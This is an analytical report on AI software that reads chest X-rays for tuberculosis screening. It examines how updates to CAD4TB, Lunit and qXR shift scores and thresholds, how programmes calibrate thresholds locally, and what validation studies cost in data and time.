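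The threshold also varied more between X-ray machines in the newer version. Across the five types of machine, it ranged from 51 to 54 for version 6 and from 7 to 39 for version 7. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each type of machine had only 17 to 89 people with tuberculosis. The narrow range for version 6 also partly reflects how closely its scores were grouped. Half of them lay between 45 and 61, so a difference of three points covered many people. Even so, a programme with several types of machine could have used one threshold for version 6 with little trouble, then found that this no longer worked after upgrading to version 7.

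### Lunit in Viet Nam

Scores from Lunit's software moved in the opposite direction. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 on X-rays of 2,708 people from mobile screening events in Ho Chi Minh City. Xpert Ultra had found tuberculosis in 280 of them. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 in the old version to 0.61 in the new one. Scores rose for people both with and without the disease.

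The researchers first set the old version's threshold at 0.217, which gave a sensitivity of 90.4%. They then tested the new version at the same threshold and at 0.480, which restored the original sensitivity.

| Version and threshold | People referred | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.217 | 1,568 | 253 | 27 | 1,315 |
| New, 0.217 | 2,138 | 270 | 10 | 1,868 |
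| New, 0.480 | 1,633 | 253 | 27 | 1,380 |

Keeping the old threshold after the update would have meant 570 more referrals, an increase of 36%, to find 17 more cases. Each extra case would have taken about 34 tests, compared with about six tests per case before the update. Some programmes would accept this, because people whose cases are missed can infect others. The Delhi programme needed 19 tests for each case it found. But a laboratory with capacity for 1,600 tests could not handle 2,138, and the programme should decide whether to test more people rather than have the number rise because of a software update.

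The extra cases also do not show that the new version is better at finding tuberculosis, because almost any CAD product finds more cases when it refers 79% of people instead of 58%. With its threshold at 0.480, the new version found the same number of cases as the old one and referred 65 more people, or 4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The new version had a significantly higher AUC (0.78 versus 0.76). Most of the improvement was at thresholds that gave between 25% and 75% sensitivity, which are too strict for screening. Above 75% sensitivity, the two ROC curves mostly overlapped. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a higher AUC even if a screening programme would gain little or nothing from the new version.

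The improvement was also concentrated in people who had had tuberculosis before. Among them, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, while among everyone else it stayed at 0.81. The largest clear gain was in men aged 55 and over with past tuberculosis, from 0.63 to 0.72. In South Africa and Lesotho, CAD4TB's update also improved results most in former patients, with the AUC rising from 0.68 to 0.76 in that group and from 0.87 to 0.89 in everyone else. But even the new version of CAD4TB did worse in former patients than the old version did in people who had never had the disease.

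The Vietnamese figures show what a change of threshold can do, but a screening camp should not rely on them. A radiologist chose most of the people who gave sputum, and chose them because their X-rays looked like tuberculosis, so the library has few normal X-rays. Only 3,231 of the 30,135 people screened had an Ultra test. Both versions would have flagged a much smaller share of everyone screened than of the people in the library. Codlin and colleagues say that nobody should use this library to choose a threshold for a programme.

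Lunit ran both versions itself, without seeing the patients' test results. After comparing 12 products in 2021, the researchers had given the companies Xpert results to train on. If the new library included any X-rays from that comparison, the newer version could have had an advantage.

### Two versions of qXR in Lima

An update can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* covers hospital patients in Lima, Peru, who had a cough or a high risk of tuberculosis. Of the 387 with a culture result, 65 had the disease. qXR's AUC was 0.780 in version 3 and 0.779 in version 4, which was not yet on sale. qXR's developer, Qure.ai, ran both versions without knowing the patients' test results.

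The study had only 65 tuberculosis cases, so it could have missed a small difference. Many patients also had other lung problems, which made them difficult to classify. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, version 4 found 59 of the 65 cases but had a specificity of only 32%. At a threshold of 0.7, it missed no additional cases and spared 39 more of the 322 people without tuberculosis an unnecessary referral.

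### Which version is it?

Users can adjust for an update only if they know which version they have. Codlin and colleagues' paper reports version numbers inconsistently. The newer version is 3.9.0.1 in most of the paper but 3.9.1.0 in the introduction, and the older one, 3.1.0.0, also appears as 3.2.0.0. These may be misprints, but a screening programme using version 3.2.0.0 cannot tell whether the results apply to its software. The five-product study in Dhaka, published years earlier, lists Lunit's version as 4.9, so a higher number does not necessarily mean newer software.

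Default thresholds are also unclear. Codlin and colleagues give Lunit's default as 0.50, a setting at which the old version missed 26% of the people with tuberculosis in their library and the new one missed 10%. But *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* gives the company's recommended threshold for version 3.1.4 as 15 out of 100.

Delft Imaging's version labels are also confusing. Its release list, *CAD4TB*, shows software versions 4.11.0 to 4.12.2 under the product name CAD4TB 5 and omits version 7. But according to *API v2*, Delft's guide for programmers, the system can return the exact version, such as 7.0.1, with each result. A programme that stores this number with every score can later work out when an update took effect.

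### What developers disclose

Researchers who have studied these updates want companies to explain what has changed. Codlin and colleagues point out that programmes could quickly adopt an update that only makes the software faster or alters its screens. When an update changes the algorithm, however, they say that so far only the programmes' own investigations have revealed how it affects accuracy. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require companies to describe the changes between versions and advise users on how to adopt them. Qin and colleagues propose an independent centre that would test new versions quickly.

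These critics are the main source for the companies' side of the argument. Fehr and colleagues write that developers have treated information about changes between versions as proprietary, and Qin and colleagues call the algorithms "the utmost business secret". Companies have a clear commercial reason to keep a network's design and training data secret, since a competitor could learn from either. That reason is much weaker for withholding how a new version changes scores, because any customer could measure this by running both versions on the same X-rays.

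Developers disclose some technical details of their software. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes version 3.2 of qXR, including the type of neural network and the size of the training set, which was about 4 million X-rays, roughly two thirds of them from India. These details are useful background for a buyer, but they cover only one version, so they don't show a programme that is about to update how its referrals will change.

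Delft Imaging has since warned users, on the *Settings* page of its online manual, that the right threshold can vary between versions of CAD4TB, and it offers help with a study to find it. Yet the same page gives 60 as the initial threshold for all installations. At that threshold, version 7 found 88% of cases in Dhaka. In KwaZulu-Natal, it missed a third of cases at a threshold of 40, so it would have missed at least as many at 60.

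Delft Imaging's *Changelog* lists many fixes and new features, including a page for running and exporting version 7 results, but it does not mention retraining or changes in scores. The log covers the surrounding software as well as CAD4TB, so Delft may describe the algorithm elsewhere, such as in its 2021 white paper on version 7. But a user who relied on the changelog would not learn that the threshold needed to be reviewed.

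It is unclear who can change the threshold. The Stop TB Partnership tells programmes that only the manufacturer can, but according to Delft's changelog, users can now set it themselves. Customers who buy CAD4TB through the partnership's supply arm can have Delft choose a threshold using up to 200 local X-rays, but only once, and a later update could make that threshold wrong.

Companies could publish old and new scores for a shared set of X-rays without revealing how their software works. Programmes would then know before installing an update whether scores had shifted, and in which direction. They would still need local data to choose a new threshold, because the same CAD4TB update lowered the threshold by 12 points in Dhaka and by 31 in South Africa and Lesotho.

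## Choosing a threshold for a local population

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another, even when the software version is the same. *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) found that CAD4TB version 7 reached 90% sensitivity in Dhaka at a threshold of 50. In the South African survey, Qin and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 3 to reach the same sensitivity. At 50, the software would have found only 64% of the South African cases.

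The other two leading products also needed much lower thresholds in South Africa.

| Product and version | Scale | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity, Dhaka | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity, South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 7 | 0–100 | 50 | 3 |
| qXR 3 | 0–1 | just under 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR 4.9 | 0–1 | just under 0.60 | 0.07 |

Thresholds from Viet Nam do not transfer to South Africa either. Those that gave more than 95% sensitivity in the Vietnamese comparison would have given 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB in South Africa.

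### Why thresholds do not transfer

At 90% sensitivity, a tenth of the people with tuberculosis score below the threshold, so the right threshold depends on the people whose disease is hardest for the software to detect. CAD4TB gave people with tuberculosis a median score of 97 in the Dhaka version comparison but only 70 in South Africa, where a quarter of them scored 27 or less.

Severity is probably a large part of the explanation. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), a toolkit for screening programmes, notes that cases found in the community tend to be less severe than those found in clinics. Nearly everyone in Dhaka had symptoms, while most of the South African cases had none. The South African researchers also used culture, and 61 of their 258 cases were positive on culture but not counted as positive on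 Xpert Ultra. The Dhaka study used only Xpert, so it would not have counted these people as cases. The signs of TB on their X-rays were probably fainter than average.

Lung scars from past tuberculosis raise scores in people with and without current disease. At a threshold of 0.5 in South Africa, qXR found 87% of cases among former patients and 77% among everyone else. Its specificity was 37% among former patients and 87% among everyone else. Former patients made up 35% of the cases there, which should have pushed the thresholds up, so scars cannot explain why South Africa needed lower ones.

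Older people without tuberculosis also tend to score higher. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened with qXR in Uganda. Of those aged 40 and over, 26% scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of younger people, although the programme found tuberculosis about equally often in both groups.

HIV can have the opposite effect. According to WHO, people with HIV are less likely to have cavities in their lungs, so their tuberculosis is harder to see. A quarter of the South African cases were known to have HIV.

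The right threshold also depends on the X-ray equipment, which is why researchers in the Lesotho and South Africa trial had to reset CAD4TB's thresholds. A Vietnamese team quoted in the Stop TB Partnership's practical guide, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, also noticed that the software performed differently with different brands of machine, though the guide gives no figures.

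Verification bias also affects the measured accuracy at each threshold. In Uganda, qXR had a specificity of 84% and an estimated sensitivity of 90% at a threshold of 0.1. Three earlier studies of qXR version 3 found specificities from under 50% to 62% at similar sensitivity. Sung and colleagues attributed these lower specificities to the studies counting only people with a sputum result.

The sensitivity estimate for Uganda depends partly on an assumption about people who scored below 0.1, because the programme did not test them. A threshold of 0.5 would find 79% of all cases if 0.1% of these people had tuberculosis, but only 66% if 0.3% did.

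The Dhaka and South African studies differed in nearly all of these ways at once, so they cannot show how much each one contributed.

### Weighing missed cases against unnecessary tests

A programme that knows the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold still has to decide how many unnecessary tests are worth doing to find one more case. The best threshold is the value of t that gives the lowest expected cost per person screened:

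C_FN × p × (1 − Se(t)) + C_FP × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(t))

Here, p is the share of screened people who have tuberculosis, and Se(t) and Sp(t) are the sensitivity and specificity at threshold t. C_FN is the cost of a false negative (a person with tuberculosis whom the software misses), including the harm to that person and to anyone they infect. C_FP is the cost of a false positive (a person without tuberculosis whom the programme refers for a test), which is mainly the price of the test and the time of staff and patient.

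Only the ratio of C_FN to C_FP affects the choice of threshold, so a programme does not have to put a price on a missed case. It can instead decide how many unnecessary tests it is willing to do to avoid missing one case.

Qin and colleagues modelled 9,000 people, 2% of whom had tuberculosis, which means 180 people with the disease and 8,820 without it. With the South African results for CAD4TB, the two thresholds below would give these outcomes:

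| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.9% | 55.7% | 162 | 18 | 3,907 |
| 12 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 146 | 34 | 2,593 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 12 avoids about 1,314 false referrals but misses about 16 more cases, or one more missed case for every 82 false referrals avoided. The higher threshold is better only if missing a case does less harm than 82 false referrals.

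WHO's toolkit assumes that an Xpert test costs $13, so 82 tests cost about $1,070, not counting staff and transport. The trial in Lesotho and South Africa cost $5,454 per case found. By that standard, finding another case for $1,070 in tests is cheap, and a programme whose laboratory has capacity for the extra tests should choose 3.

The ratio of 82 is a rough estimate because it depends on just 23 people in the South African sample who had tuberculosis and scored between the two thresholds. Sampling error in that number alone could put the true ratio between about 60 and 135. The sample also included only people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, so the result may not apply to everyone who comes to a screening camp.

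The case for a higher threshold is also stronger where tuberculosis is rarer, because raising the threshold avoids more false referrals for each additional case missed. With the same sensitivities and specificities, the higher threshold would avoid about 333 false referrals per additional missed case if 0.5% of people had tuberculosis, but only about 9 if 15% had it.

Programmes may also differ in how serious they consider a missed case. According to the Stop TB Partnership's guide, immigration screening needs very high sensitivity, while large community programmes are usually limited by their budget for tests.

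The formula gives every unnecessary referral the same weight, but a referral does more harm when the laboratory is full. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes a programme in Ogun State, Nigeria, where 41% of people scored 40 or more on CAD4TB during a trial phase. About 96 people a day needed testing, but the programme's two Xpert machines could run only 32 tests a day. More than 35% of the samples had to go to another laboratory or wait longer than the 48-hour target. When a laboratory is this full, each additional referral delays results for everyone, including people who have tuberculosis.

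### WHO's calibration toolkit

WHO's toolkit, which it developed with the Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases (TDR), is the most rigorous method available for finding a local threshold. It has five main steps:

1. Define the population and setting. Patients in a city hospital, miners at a health centre and people in a rural community may each need a separate study.
2. Collect X-rays and sputum results from people who represent that population, whatever their symptoms or scores.
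3. Run the software on every X-ray.
4. Enter the scores and sputum results into an online tool, along with the population size, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a test.
5. Compare the missed cases, unnecessary tests and costs at each threshold, and choose one.

A standard formula for estimating a proportion gives the number of confirmed cases a study needs. It multiplies the expected sensitivity by one minus that sensitivity and by 1.96², where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence, then divides by the square of the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, which the toolkit rounds to 138. The study also needs at least 138 people without tuberculosis. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, the study needs 246 cases, because an estimated proportion varies more by chance when the true value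 is closer to 50%.

Researchers who recruit people without knowing who has tuberculosis must test far more than 138. The costs below assume $13 per test.

| Share with tuberculosis | People to test for 138 cases | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 |
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 |

The toolkit also allows a study of 276 people whose sputum results are already known, half of them with tuberculosis. This is much cheaper, but the sample may not resemble the people the programme will screen. If the cases come from a clinic, they will probably be sicker than cases found by screening the community, and the resulting threshold will be too high.

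WHO suggests recent prevalence surveys as a source of cases for community screening. Most of these surveys do not meet the toolkit's requirement to test everyone. The cases they miss are likely to have low scores, which again makes the threshold too high.

Even a study that follows the toolkit exactly leaves some uncertainty. With 138 cases, a threshold that seems to give 90% sensitivity could give anything from 85% to 95%, and its position depends on the lowest-scoring 14 or so people with TB. In South Africa, CAD4TB's sensitivity dropped by nine percentage points as the threshold rose from 3 to 12, so an error of a few points in the threshold can matter.

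Creswell and colleagues consider such studies impractical for most programmes because they are expensive and delay the use of the software to guide care. WHO suggests that countries planning to buy the software start collecting X-rays and sputum results beforehand, which would shorten the delay.

### Adjusting the threshold during screening

Researchers at Google and the Stop TB Partnership designed a method called iterative threshold calibration for programmes that cannot wait for a full study. A programme starts with a threshold from the literature or the vendor and sets a target, such as 90% sensitivity or a certain reduction in Xpert tests. It then tests a sample of the people it screens, calculates how close it is and adjusts the threshold. It repeats these steps, adding each new sample to the earlier ones, until it reaches the target.

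To measure sensitivity, the programme has to test people who score below the threshold as well as those who score above it. If it only wants a certain share of Xpert tests to be positive, it can test just the people who score above the threshold.

Early estimates are imprecise. If 2% of people have tuberculosis, a first sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 90% will have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A programme that stops as soon as its estimate reaches the target may have had a lucky sample. Combining the samples also assumes that they come from similar people, which may be wrong if the X-ray van has moved from a city to a rural area. Creswell and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method was still in pilot testing.

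The Stop TB Partnership's guide also describes a simpler approach, reactive adjustment. Staff test some people who score below the threshold but have other signs of tuberculosis. If a "considerable number" have the disease, staff lower the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If too few of the people above the threshold have tuberculosis, staff raise it. This takes little analysis, but the guide does not define "considerable". Reactive adjustment also provides no information about people below the threshold who have no other signs of tuberculosis, since they are not tested.

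### Matching a human reader or the laboratory's capacity

A programme that employs radiologists can choose the threshold at which the software refers the same share of people as they do. For this it needs only X-rays that the radiologists have read, not sputum results. With sputum results, it can match the radiologists' sensitivity instead. Kazemzadeh and colleagues tested a threshold designed to resemble radiologists' performance in Zambia and another chosen for high sensitivity.

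Software that matches radiologists' referral rate may still refer different people. The number of cases it finds also depends on how suspicious an X-ray has to be before the radiologists refer someone. In Dhaka, radiologists marked 15% of X-rays as highly suggestive of tuberculosis and another 30% as possible tuberculosis. Referring only the first group would have found 39% of cases, while referring both would have found 88.5%. Software matched to the stricter standard could find a similarly small share of cases.

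A programme can also set the threshold according to its laboratory's capacity. If it screens 100 people a day and the laboratory can test 30, it can pick the threshold that 30% of past scores exceed. This keeps the laboratory from being overwhelmed but may miss many cases. In the South African study, Qin and colleagues considered a programme that could test only 10% of people. Lunit performed best under this limit and would still have missed a quarter of the cases.

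### The Manila programme

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, used both methods in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team set and changed the threshold for CAD4TB version 7.

Before the software arrived, radiologists in the programme's X-ray truck had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%. The team ran CAD4TB on the same X-rays, and the 224th highest score was 27.03. It chose a slightly lower threshold of 25 to find more cases at the start, planning to raise it if necessary.

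The truck screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could accept about 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, so the software could refer at most 35% of the people screened. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. About eight months later, in July 2023, the team raised the threshold again, to 32.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive Xpert among those tested | Cases found per 100 people screened |
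|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2 |

The results at 25 are based on only two cases. The paper's total of 14,739 people screened is also 999 higher than the sum of the three groups, with no explanation for the difference.

The second increase was made for efficiency, since the laboratory could already handle the referrals at a threshold of 28. The team checked how often Xpert was positive in each score range and found only 7 cases among the 473 people who scored from 28 to 31. Carnimeo and colleagues also calculated how many cases higher thresholds would have missed among people who scored 28 or more. The last column shows the trade-off for each step up from the row above.

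| Threshold | Xpert tests | Cases found | Tests avoided per additional case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 10 |

Raising the threshold to 32 makes sense if the programme would rather avoid 57 tests than find one more case. Each further increase saves fewer tests per missed case. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The paper's discussion section gives the loss as 15.5%, but that figure includes only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.

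The programme tested people below the threshold only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned, so none of these figures gives the software's true sensitivity. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity in the same group of people, so the two figures must come from different groups or contain an error.

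The referral rate stayed between 32% and 34% for months at a threshold of 28. This showed that the laboratory could handle the referrals, but not that sensitivity was stable. When few people have tuberculosis, most referrals are false positives, so the referral rate mainly reflects specificity.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. If the software flags 18 of the 20 and 294 of the others, the programme refers 312 people. The programme then moves to an area where disease is at an earlier stage, and the software flags only 12 of 20 cases but 300 of the others. The programme still refers 312 people, although sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 60%. The share of referred people who test positive would fall from 5.8% to 3.8%, but staff could easily attribute this to less tuberculosis in the area.

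Manila's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of cases found per 100 people screened fell from 4.9 to 4.2 after the second increase, a drop of 14%. The team's analysis had predicted a loss of only 2%. The difference could be due to chance, less tuberculosis among the people who came later, or more missed cases below the threshold.

The team's approach helped staff accept the software. They were reluctant at first to raise the threshold, but the test results for each range of scores convinced them that few cases would be missed. Some still worried about X-rays that looked abnormal to them but scored below the threshold. The programme also bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them, so it did not rely only on the threshold to control the laboratory's workload.

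### Separate thresholds for different groups

A programme can set a separate threshold for each group, so that the software misses about the same share of cases in all of them. In South Africa, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 to reach 90% sensitivity in people who had never had tuberculosis and 0.34 in those who had.

The method needs much more data, because WHO's minimum of 138 cases applies to each group. The South African study had only 91 cases among people with past tuberculosis, so the threshold of 0.34 depends on the scores of about nine people. Staff also need to know whether each person has had tuberculosis before, and someone who has forgotten an earlier illness or doesn't mention it will get the wrong threshold.

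Sung and colleagues had a different aim in Uganda. For each age and sex group, they set the threshold at the score where about 2% of people would test positive, or one case per 50 tests. Under the cost formula, if missing a case is as bad as 49 unnecessary tests, a programme should test everyone whose chance of having tuberculosis is above 2%.

| Group | Threshold for about a 2% chance of a positive test |
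|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

The separate thresholds raised estimated sensitivity only slightly, to 76.9% from 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity. When Sung and colleagues used a 1% chance instead, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to random variation. They also chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same people, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy.

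A programme that sets each group's threshold at the same probability of disease can find a smaller share of the cases in a low-risk group. In the Ugandan data, among people who scored at least 0.1 and tested positive, a single threshold of 0.6 would find 83% of the men and 80% of the women. Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, close to those that Sung and colleagues calculated by sex alone, would find 87% and 75%. The programme would find more cases overall for the same number of tests, but women with tuberculosis would be more likely to go undiagnosed. A programme has to decide whether that is acceptable, and it cannot do so with the cost formula.

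### Using the vendor's default when data are scarce

Many programmes start with the vendor's default because they have no local data. A Vietnamese programme described in *Active case finding to detect symptomatic and subclinical pulmonary tuberculosis disease* used qXR's preset threshold of 0.50. Mozambique's national tuberculosis programme adopted the same default until it could calibrate locally, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026), a study of people with advanced HIV in Maputo. Neither WHO's 2021 recommendation nor its 2025 statement on six products sets a universal threshold, according to *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026).

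A default threshold requires no local calibration, and because it is fixed in advance, nobody can adjust it to make local results look better. It may also be safer than a threshold calibrated on very few cases. If a programme has only 20 confirmed cases, its threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the two or three people with the lowest scores, and one unusual X-ray could change it substantially. Creswell and colleagues note that qXR's preset threshold has performed very well in some studies.

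The same threshold can give very different sensitivities in different products. In South Africa, a threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 89% for Nexus, 81% for qXR and less than 50% for ChestEye and XrayAME. A country that uses several products cannot treat them equally by giving them all the same threshold.

The default also seems to be too high for community screening more often than too low. At 0.5, qXR version 3 found about 93% of cases in Dhaka, where nearly everyone had symptoms, but 81% in the South African survey and an estimated 79% or less in Uganda. CAD4TB's default of 60 would have missed at least a quarter of the cases in Manila. A community programme without local data therefore has good reason to start below the default, at the lowest threshold its laboratory can handle, and raise it later if the results justify doing so.

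Starting with a low threshold also produces more useful data. A programme that tests everyone above 0.1 can calculate how many of its cases any higher threshold would have missed, but starting at 0.5 provides almost no data on people with lower scores. The Ugandan programme began at 0.5 and lowered its threshold to 0.1 over five months. It eventually found 55 people with tuberculosis who had scored between 0.1 and 0.5, using about 83 tests for each person found. The Manila team could calculate the effect of a threshold of 60 only because it had tested people who scored from 28 to 59. If it had started at 60, it would have sent most of those 88 people home without a test.

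## The data and time needed to validate a new version

A screening programme that upgrades its software needs to know how accurate the new version is, and measuring that reliably takes many patients and a lot of time. WHO has estimated how many patients are needed, in a draft specification for its prequalification programme. The work began in July 2022 with WHO's *Request for Proposals* (2022), a tender for a contractor to write the standards. By February 2024, the draft was in its eleventh revision (WHO, 2024). WHO does not appear to have published a final version, although it opened prequalification to CAD software as a pilot in 2026.

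### A paired test against human readers

The draft calls for a paired study, in which the software and human readers assess the same people's X-rays without access to each other's results or the reference test. WHO wants at least three radiologists on the panel, data from at least two WHO regions, and separate evidence for screening and triage. Companies must also report accuracy at the threshold they recommend to customers.

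Suppose 100 people in such a study have tuberculosis. The readers and the software both find 80 of them, only the readers find 10, only the software finds 5, and both miss 5. The readers' sensitivity is 90% and the software's is 85%. The whole difference comes from the 15 people on whom they disagree.

The 2021 guideline allowed other brands if they were not inferior to the three products that WHO's panel had reviewed. The draft compares software with human readers instead, so nobody has to obtain working copies of a competitor's old software. However, specificity ranged from 14% to 63% among the readers in WHO's evidence on screening, and a company could make the test easier by recruiting weak readers. WHO asks companies to report the readers' training and experience, which should make weak readers easier to spot.

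The draft also gives the margin missing from the guideline, 10 to 20 percentage points. This is generous. If readers find 90% of cases, software that finds 80% misses twice as many people, and software that finds 70% misses three times as many. WHO notes that its source documents do not specify how small a difference would be acceptable.

### Why the required number rises so steeply

WHO calculated sample sizes for 90% power, which means that nine in ten studies of that size will show that the software is non-inferior if it is as good as assumed. The figures below assume that human readers have 90% sensitivity. The last three columns apply to prospective studies, which recruit people without knowing who has tuberculosis.

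| Margin | True sensitivity of the software | Confirmed cases needed | People to recruit if 5% have tuberculosis | If 2% have it | If 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point below readers | 257 | 6,140 | 15,350 | 30,700 |
| 10 points | 5 points below readers | 758 | 16,560 | 41,900 | 84,800 |
| 20 points | 1 point below readers | 90 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 points | 5 points below readers | 136 | 3,320 | 8,300 | 16,600 |

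At 5% prevalence, 5,140 people would contain 257 cases on average. WHO's figure is 1,000 higher to allow for uncertainty about the prevalence.

The number of cases depends mainly on the gap between the margin and the software's true shortfall. WHO's figures fit a standard approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level:

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / (m − d)²

Here, n is the number of cases, m is the margin and d is the true shortfall. V measures variability and rises as the software and the readers disagree about more cases. The value 1.645 sets the 5% significance level, and 1.282 sets the 90% power.

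With a margin of 10 points, software that is 1 point worse than the readers leaves a gap of 9 points, and software that is 5 points worse leaves a gap of 5. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a study of the 5-point-worse software needs about three times as many cases. If the software were 8 points worse, the gap would be 2 points and the study would need roughly 5,000 cases. Software that is 10 or more points worse should fail regardless of the study's size.

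A company therefore has to guess how good its product is before it can plan the study. If it assumes a shortfall of 1 point and recruits 257 cases, but the product turns out to be 5 points worse, the product has only about an even chance of passing, even though it is within the margin.

WHO's recommended minimum sample sizes are based on different assumed shortfalls. For case–control studies, which select people whose diagnosis is already known, WHO recommends at least 760 cases, which allows for a 5-point shortfall. For prospective screening studies at 2% prevalence, it recommends more than 15,350 people, about 307 of them cases, which allows for a 1-point shortfall. Allowing for 5 points would take 41,900 people, and the equivalent minimum for triage would rise from about 3,100 to 8,280.

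The recommended minimum of 1,500 people without tuberculosis may also be too low. The draft's own calculation gives 1,788 if readers have 60% specificity and the software's is 5 percentage points lower.

Few published studies have more than 760 cases. Among the five comparisons of competing products, only those in Dhaka and the seven countries do. The South African study had 258 cases, just enough to test a 10-point margin if the software is only 1 point worse than the readers. The KwaZulu-Natal study of three CAD4TB versions had 99 cases.

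These sample sizes are also for a single population. WHO wants enough cases to estimate accuracy in important groups, such as people with HIV, older people and people who have had tuberculosis before. In the South African study, a quarter of the cases had HIV, or 65 people. At that proportion, a study would need about 3,000 cases in total to include 758 with HIV.

WHO's calibration toolkit assumes a price of $13 for each Xpert test. At that price, testing 16,560 people would cost about $215,000, and testing 41,900 would cost about $545,000. Neither figure includes X-rays, cultures or staff.

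Comparing a new version with the previous one could require fewer cases, because two versions of the same product should disagree less often than software and a radiologist. If they disagreed on 10% of cases and the new version's sensitivity were 1 point lower, the formula would give about 106 cases for a 10-point margin. But few programmes would want an update that could lower sensitivity by 10 points, and a 5-point margin would require about 535 cases.

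### Thresholds that drift in use

WHO included the 5-point shortfall because it does not expect programmes to match the sensitivity seen in evaluations, where researchers choose the threshold after learning who has tuberculosis. WHO warns that, in use, the threshold "will drift due to mis-calibration". Even if the threshold stays the same, the sensitivity it gives can change.

Five points may be optimistic. At the same threshold, CAD4TB version 7 was 26 points less sensitive in the South African survey than in Dhaka, and in KwaZulu-Natal it was 22 points less sensitive than version 6. Both losses exceed even the 20-point margin, so a larger study would only confirm the failure. A successful validation therefore applies only to the version and threshold tested, in people like those in the study.

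For screening, WHO suggests it might be better to match the software's specificity, rather than its sensitivity, to that of human readers, because poorer health systems often cannot afford the extra tests that false positives lead to. This would protect laboratories from a surge in referrals, but the software might then find fewer cases than the readers do.

### How long evaluations have taken

The main evaluations took between seven months and three and a half years to produce published results.

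| Evaluation | Starting point | Results published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's 2021 guideline | Cut-off date for products, January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months |
| South African comparison, products invited at the start | First contact with companies, January to August 2021 | July 2024 | 35–42 months |
| South African comparison, Nexus | Company asked to join, December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
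| WHO's list of six products | Open call, 2024 | June 2025 | At most 17 months |

The X-rays can be even older. The South African survey took its images between August 2017 and July 2019, so the newest were almost five years old when Qin and colleagues published their comparison.

Running the software takes little of this time. In the Vietnamese comparison, companies returned their scores within a week. Nexus joined the South African study about two years after most of its competitors but still appeared in the same paper because the researchers already had the images, the sputum results and a server. Collecting patients' data, negotiating access and publishing the findings probably take much longer. WHO's advisory group considered the six products in January 2025, but WHO did not announce the decision until June.

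The software changes while a study is under way. Fehr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Delft Imaging updated CAD4TB every year. At that rate, a study lasting 42 months would span three updates.

The record for major versions is more mixed. WHO's 2021 evidence covered CAD4TB 6, qXR 2 and Lunit 4.9. The Vietnamese comparison, published later that year, tested CAD4TB 7 and qXR 3, so two of the three versions behind the guideline had successors within months of its publication, if not before. The study of migrants to the United States published results for these two old versions under their brand names in 2023, when both had been out of date for at least a year.

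The South African results stayed current for longer. They covered CAD4TB 7, qXR 3 and Lunit 4.9, none of which had clearly been superseded by July 2024. CAD4TB 7 was still current in November 2025, when a Thai product file on the website of RCRT (2026) gave 7 as the model number. It is less clear how long the other two remained current. Researchers in Lima tested qXR 4 before it went on sale, but its release date is unclear, and published version numbers for Lunit are inconsistent.

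Software can change while its major version number stays the same. If Delft did update CAD4TB every year, it may have sold several different programs as version 7. In its draft, WHO asks manufacturers to explain what each part of a version number means, which would help users distinguish a retrained algorithm from a corrected menu.

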